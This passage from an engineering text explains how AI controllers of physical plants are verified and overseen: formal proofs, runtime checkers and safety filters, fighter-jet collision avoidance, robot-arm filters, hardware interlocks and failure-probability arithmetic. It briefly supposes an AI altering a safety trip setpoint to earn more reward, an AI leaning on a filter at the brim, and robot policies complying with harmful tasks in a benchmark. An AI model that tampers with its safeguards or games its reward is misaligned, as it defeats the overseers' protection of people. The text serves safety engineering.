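kD ≤ C_safe - c,

where D is the dose, c is the present concentration and k is the most that one unit of the drug can add to it. The proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq, is by induction on the number of doses. To check the network, which has five inputs and 192 hidden neurons, Sirman and colleagues used the verifier Marabou. The check covers ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 kg to 100 kg, and ranges of temperature and white blood cell count.

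Under the rule, the only safe dose when the concentration c equals the limit C_safe is zero, but the team had built the network so that its output is always above zero. They solved this by proving that the dose is negligible whenever the concentration is above 99% of the limit, and by treating a negligible dose as zero. The equipment that delivers the drug would have to do the same.

The value of k depends on how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The Rocq proof holds for any patient, but Marabou needs specific numbers, so a patient with different values needs a new check. If a patient's kidneys deteriorate during treatment, the earlier check may no longer apply.

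Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. VerSAILLE has the same weakness because it relies on nnenum. The team trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it doses.

### Training a certificate and verifying it

If no proved envelope exists, engineers can train a second network to serve as B or V. Training doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere, so a verifier has to check them. The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN. The user combines the plant model, the controller and the certificate into one formula, and the verifier tries to prove that its value has the right sign throughout a box of states.

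The conditions only need to hold inside the invariant, which is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove, for each state in the box, that either the state lies outside the invariant, or V falls by the required amount and the next state is still in the box. Close to the target, V and its change both approach zero, which leaves no margin for the verifier's bounds, so the tutorial allows a small tolerance or leaves out a small region around the target.

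The worked examples are small, with one or two state variables and network layers of 16 neurons. Li and colleagues also mention a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Training its controller with the verifier's bounds produced a network five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. An invariant removes the time limit, but the verifier still has to split the box of states, so plants with many variables remain hard to verify.

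### When the computer rounds

Szász and colleagues had to sabotage networks before rounding errors could make a verifier give a wrong answer. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that, even without sabotage, some envelopes that are safe in exact arithmetic fail with any error, however small.

One example is a robot that can only move towards a wall or stand still. It may move at any speed that doesn't take it past the wall before its next command. With exact numbers, it never hits the wall. But if its actual speed is always slightly higher than the commanded speed, the robot creeps forward even when commanded to stop, and eventually hits the wall. Braking earlier only delays the crash. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem. A tank with a leaking inlet and no drain has the same problem, because it will eventually overflow however strictly the filling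 commands are limited.

The researchers describe this as a game in which a player called Demon chooses the commands. An opponent called Angel chooses the errors, within a fixed bound, and controls the surroundings. An envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the plant safe by choosing commands from it. The envelope for the cruise-control network failed this test because it relied on full braking delivering exactly the maximum force. The team wrote a more cautious version and proved it safe for errors of up to 1% of full braking.

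A robust envelope only shows that safe commands exist, so the network still has to choose them. The verifier now has to show that every command the network gives remains safe after the worst permitted error. For the tank with an error of up to δ, the rule becomes

u ≤ 2.00 - x - δ,

and the network obeys it for any δ up to 0.05 m.

Finally, a program called Daisy generates code for the network in *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores each value with a set number of digits. Daisy calculates the largest rounding error the code can make and adds digits until this error is within the bound. The guarantee proved for exact numbers then also holds for the code that runs on the chip.

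| Network | Check with exact numbers | Check with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min |
| Cruise control, choice of three accelerations | 59 s | 1 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min |

All four networks passed. Generating the code took another one and a half to two hours for each. When a network chooses from a short list and two options score almost equally, a tiny rounding error can change the choice, so the proof has to show that either option would be safe in those states.

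A generous error bound can also make the chip faster. The robot's controller remains safe with errors of up to 0.25 in its speed, so Daisy could limit each number to 17 bits instead of 32. This cut the computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

### Wear, retraining and larger surges

The same error bound can cover a worn valve. Suppose the tank's inlet valve leaks, raising the level at every step by 0.02 m more than the controller commanded. The next level is at most 1.97 m, so the tank is still safe forever, but only 0.03 m of the 0.05 m bound is left for surges and rounding. If the leak, surges and rounding together exceed 0.05 m, the guarantee no longer applies. Someone has to keep measuring the valve, because the proof doesn't show when that happens.

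The tank is much less sensitive to errors in its level sensor. With perfect valves, the sensor can read up to 0.50 m too low without causing an overflow, because the network stops filling when the reading reaches 1.5 m. A jammed sensor is worse because its error grows as the level rises, so no fixed bound covers it.

Retraining changes the network but not the physics, so the envelope and its proof remain valid. Engineers only have to repeat the network check, which took Teuber and colleagues between 47 seconds and five minutes for the cruise-control networks.

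A change in the safety specification can be harder to handle. If a repair lowered the tank's permitted level to 1.4 m, the network would break the new limit, because it fills the tank to 1.5 m. Lv and colleagues studied a similar case, in which a new obstacle appears after a machine enters service. Their program first tries to repair the barrier certificate near the obstacle. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller there, and as a last resort it retrains both for that region. It succeeded in all their tests, on four control tasks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases and took 17 times as long when it worked. The repaired controllers scored about 16% lower on their original tasks. Until the program finishes, the machine has no valid proof, so it has to wait or switch to a simpler controller.

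A disturbance outside the bound does not always cause an accident. Suppose a burst pipe adds 0.30 m when the level is 1.50 m. The level jumps to 1.80 m, which is still within the invariant that reaches up to the brim, so the guarantee applies again from the next step. The narrower invariant, from 1.00 m to 1.60 m, would give no assurance at this level. The same surge at 1.80 m would overflow the tank, because the drain removes only 0.05 m and the level would rise to 2.05 m. If such surges are possible, engineers need an invariant that allows for them, which may mean a lower target level or a larger drain.

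## A small verified checker that can overrule the AI

A proof about a particular network no longer applies once engineers retrain it, and no verifier can handle a robot model with billions of weights. But the tank's safety rule, u ≤ 2.00 - x, does not depend on the network. Engineers can therefore leave the AI unverified and put a runtime checker between it and the valves. Every 10 seconds the checker reads the level, tests the AI's command against the rule, and changes the command if it breaks the rule.

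This makes the problem much smaller, because a verifier has to show that the network obeys the rule at every level from 0 m to 2 m, while the checker tests one command at one level. The safety claim is now that the commands reaching the valves are safe whatever the AI does, not that the AI itself gives safe commands.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the checker gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the verification when the AI changes.

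### Four designs

Suppose the level is exactly 1.93 m, the valves respond at once, and a faulty AI commands +0.10 m when the rule allows at most +0.07 m. Three common designs handle this command differently.

| Design | Command that reaches the valves (m) | Next level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | +0.10 | 2.03 (overflow) |
| Simplex | -0.05 | 1.88 |
| Safety filter | +0.07 | 2.00 |
| Shielding | 0 or -0.05 | 1.93 or 1.88 |

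*Simplex* switches between two controllers. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in a compact form:

- if the AI's command would leave the plant in the safe set, use the AI's command
- otherwise, use the fallback controller's command.

The safe set must be invariant under the fallback controller, so that the switch never comes too late. For the tank, the fallback is to drain at the full rate.

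The designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If it does so as soon as its command passes the test, an AI that always commands +0.10 m cycles the level through 1.88, 1.98 and 1.93 m, and the inlet valve opens and shuts every 30 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators. A *latched* checker avoids it by leaving the fallback controller in control until a separate condition holds, such as a level below 1.5 m or an operator's approval.

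A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the AI's command that satisfies the rule. It keeps most of the command and adjusts it smoothly as the tank fills. But the level ends up exactly at the brim, so the rule needs a margin for anything that could go slightly wrong.

*Shielding* removes unsafe options before the AI chooses. It suits an AI that picks from a short list, such as "drain", "hold" and "fill". At 1.93 m the shield removes "fill", and the AI takes whichever of the other two it ranks higher. Researchers often use shields during reinforcement learning so that the AI never tries an unsafe command while learning. The drawback, Mitsch points out, is that the AI can only learn from options that engineers have already worked out and verified.

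Simplex, filters and shields all rely on the plant model to predict what a command will do. *ModelPlex*, which turned a proved envelope into a test for commands, can also produce a test of whether the real plant still fits the model. Most of the computing happens in advance, so at run time the checker only evaluates a formula on the measurements.

The level sensor was jammed at 1.20 m while the true level was 1.50 m. Any checker that used only the rule and this sensor would have approved all six commands that led to the overflow. A model test compares successive readings. After the first command of +0.10 m, the reading should have risen to 1.30 m, but it stayed at 1.20 m. The checker could then have switched to draining, with the true level at 1.60 m.

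### The filter's optimisation problem

At every step, a safety filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u - u_AI‖² over every command u that the actuators can carry out,

subject to aᵢ(x)·u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint i.

The first line measures how far the new command is from the AI's command. In the constraints, aᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that depend on the present state, x. The whole problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard software can solve very quickly. The tank has only one constraint, -u + (2.00 - x) ≥ 0, and needs no software. The answer is the smaller of the AI's command and 2.00 - x.

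For most machines, the constraints come from a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside it. If the plant moves continuously, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ -αh,

where α is a positive number. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall any further. The barrier certificates used in proofs have the opposite sign and describe a plant with one particular controller. A control barrier function only requires that *some* available command satisfies the condition in every safe state.

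The filter works only if at least one available command satisfies all the constraints, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Otherwise, the filter has nothing to send to the actuators.

### The tank at a reading of 1.90 m

With an exact sensor and valves that respond at once, a reading of 1.90 m allows any command up to +0.10 m, which is the whole range. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.02 m either way, the true level may be as high as 1.92 m, and the largest allowed command falls to +0.08 m.

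Now suppose that each command takes one step to act, and that +0.10 m is already under way. The checker has to count this pending change as well:

1.92 + 0.10 + u ≤ 2.00, so u ≤ -0.02.

Even if the AI wants to hold the level steady, the checker must order at least 0.02 m of draining.

The draining starts too late to affect the next 10 seconds. The previous check covers that period, because the checker allowed the +0.10 m only after confirming it would leave the level at or below 2.00 m.

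The checker can always find a command that passes. Let x be the true level and p the pending change. The previous check guarantees that x + p is at most 2.00 m. The new reading can be up to 0.02 m too high, and the checker adds another 0.02 m in case it is too low. Its estimate of x + p is therefore at most 2.04 m, so it never needs to drain more than 0.04 m, and the drain can remove 0.05 m. The same argument applies at every later step.

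The margin is only 0.01 m. If surges could also add up to 0.02 m per step, the same rule would sometimes require 0.06 m of draining, and the filter's problem would have no solution. Draining at the full rate would still keep the tank safe, because it removes more than a surge adds. A filter therefore needs a fallback command for when its calculation fails.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

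The longest operating record of such a checker comes from an aircraft flown by humans. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. The system is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually after losing consciousness or their sense of direction. Such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

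Auto GCAS is a Simplex design, but it has no stored map of safe states, because an F-16's state has too many dimensions. It repeatedly simulates its recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

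In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

By December 2026 the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel will fit it to its own F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The number of saves can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.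 But the saves do show that a simple checker can rescue a complicated machine when its controller has stopped working altogether.

### AI pilots with a checker behind them

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. AFRL announced that AI agents piloted it on 12 test flights in December 2022. In 2023, it flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

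Nobody had proved these agents safe. Instead, the aircraft relies on *safety trips* that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disconnect the AI, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a safety pilot.

The programme also shows the benefit of separating safety from performance. The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. An official told AFRL that the trips made it possible to fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

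During the 21 flights before the dogfights, the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are far too few to establish a low failure rate, and the automatic trips may still have disconnected the AI at times. The flights also had a trained person in the cockpit as the final fallback, which a drone or an unattended factory doesn't have.

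Researchers have since flown a filter based on control barrier functions on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so these flights tested the filter and not an AI. In an earlier simulation of the X-62A, a similar filter corrected a neural network. The researchers had designed that filter for a simpler aircraft model, so its guarantee did not automatically carry over to the more realistic one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains that they had to tune the filter's parameters to prevent violations.

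Some test programmes use several checkers at once. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned flight test of a neural network with its own checker, backed up by the aircraft's safety trips. For a smaller drone, a presentation published by MIT (2024) lists automatic limits on speed and altitude, a limiter that clips the AI's commands, and a remote pilot who can switch the AI off. The limiter is the easiest of these to build, but fixed limits alone can't make a command safe in every state, as the tank example showed.

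### Data centres and factory robots

In 2018, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described the layered checks on an AI that cools Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the AI chose the settings predicted to use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. The local control system checked these settings against its own constraints before applying them. The AI also discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules then took over.

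The system saved about 30% of cooling energy on average. The operators gave up some possible savings for safety by setting narrower limits than the equipment allowed. Mistakes in cooling are also relatively easy to recover from, because a building warms up slowly and the conventional rules are a well-tested fallback.

A robot arm beside a person has much less time. For the simulated arm described earlier, Fraunhofer IKS added several safeguards around the learned motion planner and ran 10,000 test scenarios. Each safeguard made the arm safer, and together they worked better than any one alone, which suggests that they caught different kinds of error. However, the arm completed fewer tasks, because the safeguards sometimes intervened when the AI would have finished safely without them.

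### Large robot models

The approach matters most for models that no verifier can handle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a safety filter on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm, without retraining the model for safety or examining its weights.

Their program first builds a three-dimensional map of the space that obstacles occupy. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard physics equation, to get the barrier function h, a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. The filter tests h at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the arm is holding. To cover the gaps between these points, the program treats every obstacle as slightly larger than it is.

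In a timing test with 679 points, the filter had to satisfy 1,358 constraints. Solving the quadratic program took 1.4 milliseconds on average, and the whole calculation took 8.5 milliseconds.

The researchers ran each method 1,600 times in simulation, on tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

| Method | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Completed it without a collision |
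|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Older filter, protecting only the gripper | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring held objects | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| New filter | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

The new filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 77% to 9%. Most of its advantage over the older filter came from protecting whatever the arm was carrying. The older filter completed more tasks, but the two completed about the same number without a collision, so the choice between them depends on whether a collision is worse than an unfinished task.

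A filter with a mathematical guarantee should in principle allow no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining ones to three causes: the sensors did not detect some obstacles, some objects slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's simplified contact physics sometimes stopped the arm from following its commands. The mathematics was still correct in each case, but one of its assumptions had failed.

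They also tested the filter on a real arm that put a banana into a bowl. During one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm avoided both and completed the task twice. The trial shows that the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but it is a demonstration and gives no failure rate.

The filter has another weak point. The arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so the program deletes them from the obstacle map, using boxes that an image-recognition network draws around them. If that network drew a box around someone's hand, the filter would no longer protect the hand. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead finds the target by reading the robot model's attention, the internal signals that show which part of the image it is using. This is fast enough to update at every step, so the filter can follow moving obstacles, but it makes the filter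 depend on the AI it is supposed to check.

### What the guarantee depends on

The argument for a runtime checker has four premises:

1. The checker knows the plant's true state, or has a reliable bound on the error.
2. A safe fallback exists in every state the checker allows.
3. The checker acts in time.
4. Its rule covers the hazard.

If all four hold, the plant stays safe whatever the AI does, but each of them can fail.

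A checker often reads the same sensors as the AI, so one fault can mislead both. The model test catches a sensor that jams while the tank is filling, but it can miss a slow drift. The sensor can be off by 0.02 m either way, so two successive readings can disagree with the model by 0.04 m when nothing is wrong, and the test has to tolerate that much. Suppose the sensor drifts down by 0.01 m per step while the AI holds the reading at 1.5 m. The true level then rises by 0.01 m per step, and the tank overflows in under nine minutes without the readings failing the test.

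A second, independent sensor would reveal the drift. Auto GCAS monitors the equipment it depends on and doesn't intervene if any of it has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the pilot has no protection until the failed equipment works again.

**A safe fallback.** The tank can drain and a car can usually brake, but a drone can't just stop. Even a sensible fallback can cause harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that had struck a pedestrian dragged her while pulling over.

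Designers can often find a fallback that keeps the machine moving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fixed-wing aircraft that circles in a safe place. The checker accepts a command only if the aircraft could still reach such a circle afterwards. Even the software that plans the route there can be unverified, because the checker tests each plan before accepting it. If the planner fails to find a new plan, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. This works as long as the safe place stays safe, which is harder to guarantee in a crowded city than in empty sky.

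A checker can act too late, because sensing, computing and moving all take time and the danger can grow in the meantime. In the trial with the real arm, the obstacle map was updated 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast enough obstacle would still defeat the filter, because the map would lag behind the obstacle or the arm would have to move faster than its motors allow. Some older filters use a separate vision-language model to identify obstacles. According to *Your Model Already Knows*, this is so slow that they can only do it once, at the start of a task.

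The remedy is to include the delay in the state, as in the tank example, and to set a maximum speed for anything that might approach. A longer delay or a faster obstacle requires a wider margin. Near people, the margin may become so wide that the robot can hardly work.

A checker protects only against the hazards it checks for. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that checkers for vehicles mainly deal with immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. They don't test whether a high-level command leaves enough fuel or time to finish the journey. A drone could pass every collision check and still fly too far to return.

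Engineers can add more rules, but the rules may conflict. An aircraft may have to climb to avoid a hill but stay low to avoid another aircraft. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first, which may mean breaking a less important limit. Another is to build a single checker that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying every rule, which gives better results but costs more to develop.

The problem is worse for a language model that operates a plant, because it might change a set-point, silence an alarm or tell a technician to open a valve. A filter can test the set-point as easily as any other number, but the instruction to the technician never passes through the filter.

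### The cost of intervening too often

A checker that refused every command would satisfy the safety rule but make the plant useless. A checker that is only somewhat too cautious also disrupts operation. In the tank, a checker that wrongly overruled one command in a thousand would do so about nine times a day. In one group of the robot tests, the filter reduced the share of completed tasks from 49.5% to 39.0%. It often pushed the arm off its planned path, and the model had no alternative plan.

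Unnecessary interventions can also make a plant less safe, because people switch off equipment that annoys them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery in time. By then an alert pilot would already have acted. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller safety buffers, but it gives less protection.

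The other way to reduce interventions is to improve the AI. Mitsch proposes using the checker's formula during training to lower the reward as a command gets closer to breaking the rule, so that the AI learns to avoid commands that come close. Without such a penalty, an AI trained with a filter could learn to command +0.10 m at every level and let the filter stop the filling at the brim, where even a small error in the sensor or the valves causes a spill.

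## Interlocks, trips and physical limits at the machine

A runtime checker is software that often reads the same sensors as the AI, so one jammed sensor can mislead both. Engineers therefore also build safeguards into the machinery. In the tank, a float switch hangs at 1.85 m. When the liquid lifts the float, the switch cuts power to the pump that fills the tank, whatever the AI has commanded.

The pump raises the level by at most 1 cm a second, so the water takes at least 15 seconds to rise from the switch to the brim at 2.00 m. If the pump takes up to 10 seconds to run down, the level stops at 1.95 m or lower. In the earlier example, the level sensor jammed at 1.20 m and the sixth command made the tank overflow. The float switch would have stopped the pump during the fourth command.

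Stopping the pump in this way is a *safety function*, meant to bring the plant to a safe state and kept separate from normal control. Some devices that perform safety functions contain no software, while others are computers. More software lets a device respond to more kinds of danger, but also gives it more ways to go wrong and makes it easier to tamper with.

### Limits built into the equipment

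The simplest safeguard is a pump or motor too weak to do serious harm. After a series of intrusions at American waterworks, CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021) recommended physical limits such as small chemical feed pumps and suitable gearing on valves. With a small enough pump, an intruder who took control of the sodium hydroxide feed could not raise the water's pH to a dangerous level. The limit works just as well against an AI, because the pump can't exceed its maximum output whatever command it receives.

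Suppose a pump can add at most 1 litre of a chemical an hour to a pipe that carries 10,000 litres of water an hour. While the water flows, no command can raise the concentration above about 1 part in 10,000, but if the water stops and the pump keeps running, the concentration climbs far higher. A small pump limits the rate of dosing but not the total. It also slows the plant down. Halving the capacity of the tank's pump would give people 30 seconds instead of 15 to respond after the float switch fails, but the tank would take twice as long to fill.

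Mechanical stops and relief valves act only at the limit. A steel block keeps a robot's joint from turning past a certain angle, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the spring, both without electricity. They protect against an AI that swings an arm too far or overheats a sealed vessel. But the arm can still hit someone within its permitted range, and a relief valve does nothing about a toxic product that forms at normal pressure. For first estimates, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives an assumed failure rate of 1 in 100 demands for a relief valve, with a note that the valve's effectiveness depends on the service it is used in.

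### Interlocks, drives and safety controllers

A hard-wired interlock is a switch in a circuit. When someone opens the guard door of a robot cell, the switch breaks the circuit that powers the motors, so the AI cannot move the arm. The circuit responds only to the door, so if a worker walks in and a colleague shuts the door behind them, the robot can start again unless another device detects the person inside.

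An emergency stop is a similar circuit with a person in place of the sensor. It covers dangers that no designer foresaw, if somebody notices in time and the button works. At Buncefield, an English oil depot that exploded in 2005, the control screen showed a red "stop" button for closing the tank valves. According to *Buncefield*, an account of the causes by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), the function behind the button had never existed, and some supervisors did not know this.

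The drives that feed current to a robot's motors can also limit its speed and force. A safety-rated drive monitors the motor separately from the commands it receives, and cuts the power if the speed or force passes a limit. This stops an arm that an AI swings too fast or presses too hard. But the limits don't depend on what the arm is holding, so it can still injure someone at low speed with a knife or a cup of acid.

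This gap matters because AI models often don't refuse dangerous instructions. In the RoboHarm benchmark, researchers gave three AI policies control of real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Keeping blades, heat sources and chemicals out of the arm's reach would do more to prevent such harm than a speed limit, which would do little against poisoning because poisoning needs neither speed nor force.

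A *safety-rated controller* is an industrial computer reserved for safety functions. It can combine several measurements and enforce an order of events, such as allowing a spark in a furnace only after a fan has flushed the chamber with air. Its program can contain mistakes but is usually simple enough to verify.

The German accelerator laboratory GSI uses such a program to keep people out of areas exposed to particle beams. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how GSI wrote exact requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another team at CERN checked it with PLCverif, the tool from the cooling-tower study. The checks revealed discrepancies, which the teams corrected until the program matched the requirements.

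Some of the program's functions were proprietary, and the manufacturer hides their code. The researchers simulated these functions and wrote their own versions, which behaved identically in every simulated case. The verification therefore relies on the hidden functions matching the researchers' versions in all other cases, and on PLCverif having no bug that conceals an error.

All these safeguards check a few quantities against fixed limits, so an AI can make a harmful mistake without reaching any of those limits. Suppose an AI that mixes a medicine adds twice the correct amount of the active ingredient. The level, temperature and pressure may all stay normal while the guard door stays shut. A safety controller could catch the error only if someone had given it the approved recipe and a separate way to measure the ingredients.

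### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that relied on a computer for safety. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with electrons directly, or fire a much more intense electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the intense beam came on without the target in its path, it could reach the patient at full strength.

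The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, used software mainly to make manual operation easier. For the Therac-25, the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and left the safety checks almost entirely to the software, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. The software error that caused the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, was also in the Therac-20, but according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, that machine's hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

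The comparison is unusually clear because the same error occurred in machines with and without the interlocks. It also shows how a good safety record can mislead. Years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 were evidence that the software and interlocks were safe together, but little evidence that the software was safe alone. Similarly, the AI's record of more than four years at the ENEOS distillation column would not justify removing the plant's conventional interlocks, because it was achieved with all of them in place.

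Looking back after 30 years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software now often controls the hardware backups in machines that still have them.

### What makes a safeguard independent

A safeguard protects against an AI's mistakes only if whatever caused the mistake cannot also disable the safeguard. The float switch meets this condition. It has its own sensor, so a jammed level gauge does not affect it. Its logic is a simple circuit outside the AI's computer. It stops the pump, while the AI moves the valves, so a stuck valve does not disable the switch.

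The power supply needs the same attention. Engineers usually wire such a switch so that current flows through it while the level is normal, and a broken wire or a power cut stops the pump just as a high level would. Other safeguards need power to act. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises treating everything a safety function needs, including utilities, as part of that function. If an emergency drain valve needs compressed air to open, for example, the compressor is part of the safety function.

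To be independent, the safeguard must also be one the AI cannot change. A float switch meets this requirement because a person has to move it with a spanner to change the trip height. If the trip height were instead a number in the control system, an AI with access to it could raise it from 1.85 m to 2.05 m, by mistake or because a fuller tank earned a higher reward.

Outsiders can misuse the same access. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Urge Hardening Automatic Tank Gauge Systems* (2026) describes attacks in which intruders changed the settings of tank gauges connected to the internet. A trip that took its readings from such a gauge would be no more trustworthy than the gauge.

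Attackers can target even a dedicated safety controller. In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation uncovered the intrusion. An attacker who can rewrite a safety controller could also disable it before causing an accident. Plants can guard against this by keeping safety controllers off the network that the AI uses, and by locking their programs with a physical key switch at the cabinet, which staff must turn back after each change.

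Independence also determines what engineers may count as protection. AIChE's table assumes that a normal control system fails to stop 1 in 10 developing accidents, but engineers may use this figure only if the system is not associated with the accident's cause. An AI controller that overfills a tank therefore cannot also count as a safeguard against overfilling.

### How often the float switch fails

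A float switch can jam without anyone noticing, because in normal operation the liquid never reaches it. Suppose it has 0.02 such dangerous failures a year, or one in 50 years, and someone tests it once a year. The chance that it fails during a given year is 0.02. A failure can come at any time in the year and stays hidden until the next test, so on average it lasts half a year. The probability that the switch is broken at a random moment is therefore

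λτ/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01,

where λ is the failure rate and τ the time between tests. If the level rises to 1.85 m, the switch fails to stop the pump about 1 time in 100. Engineers call this figure the *average probability of failure on demand*, a demand being any occasion when the safeguard has to act.

Now add an identical switch, so that either one can stop the pump. The chance that both fail in the same year is 0.02², or 0.0004. The tank is unprotected only after the second failure, which leaves on average the last third of the year:

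(λτ)²/3 = 0.0004/3 ≈ 0.00013, or 1 in 7,500.

This is 75 times better than one switch, but it assumes that the two fail independently. If the liquid leaves a sticky deposit, it may jam both floats. This would be a *common-cause failure*, one event that disables several safeguards at once. The usual way to allow for it, which Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, is to assume that a fixed share of failures, β, affects every switch. If β is a tenth, the probability is

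((1 - β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 = 0.00011 + 0.00100 = 0.00111, or about 1 in 900.

Shared failures account for 90% of the total, so a third identical switch would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000. Testing the original two every six months would improve it to 1 in 1,900. Using a second device that works differently, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, may reduce β.

Field data suggest that shared failures are more common than engineers have assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed a β of 15% for sensors that measure level, pressure, temperature or flow, compared with 6% in a standard handbook, and values from 11% to 20% for other equipment. The rates varied greatly between installations, so an average may not suit a particular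 plant. If the float switches resembled these sensors, the pair would fail on about 1 demand in 630, not the 1 in 1,400 that the handbook's figure implies.

The safety function also needs a relay to cut the pump's power, and the relay's probability of failure adds to that of the switches. If the relay is as reliable as one switch, one switch and the relay together fail on 1 demand in 50. Adding a second switch improves this only to 1 in 90, because both switches depend on the same relay.

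### Safety integrity levels

Standards divide safety functions into four grades, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs), by how often they may fail. The table's ranges for rare demands come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), and its hourly failure rates for frequent demands come from a poster by PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics.

| SIL | Probability of failure on a rare demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
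|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

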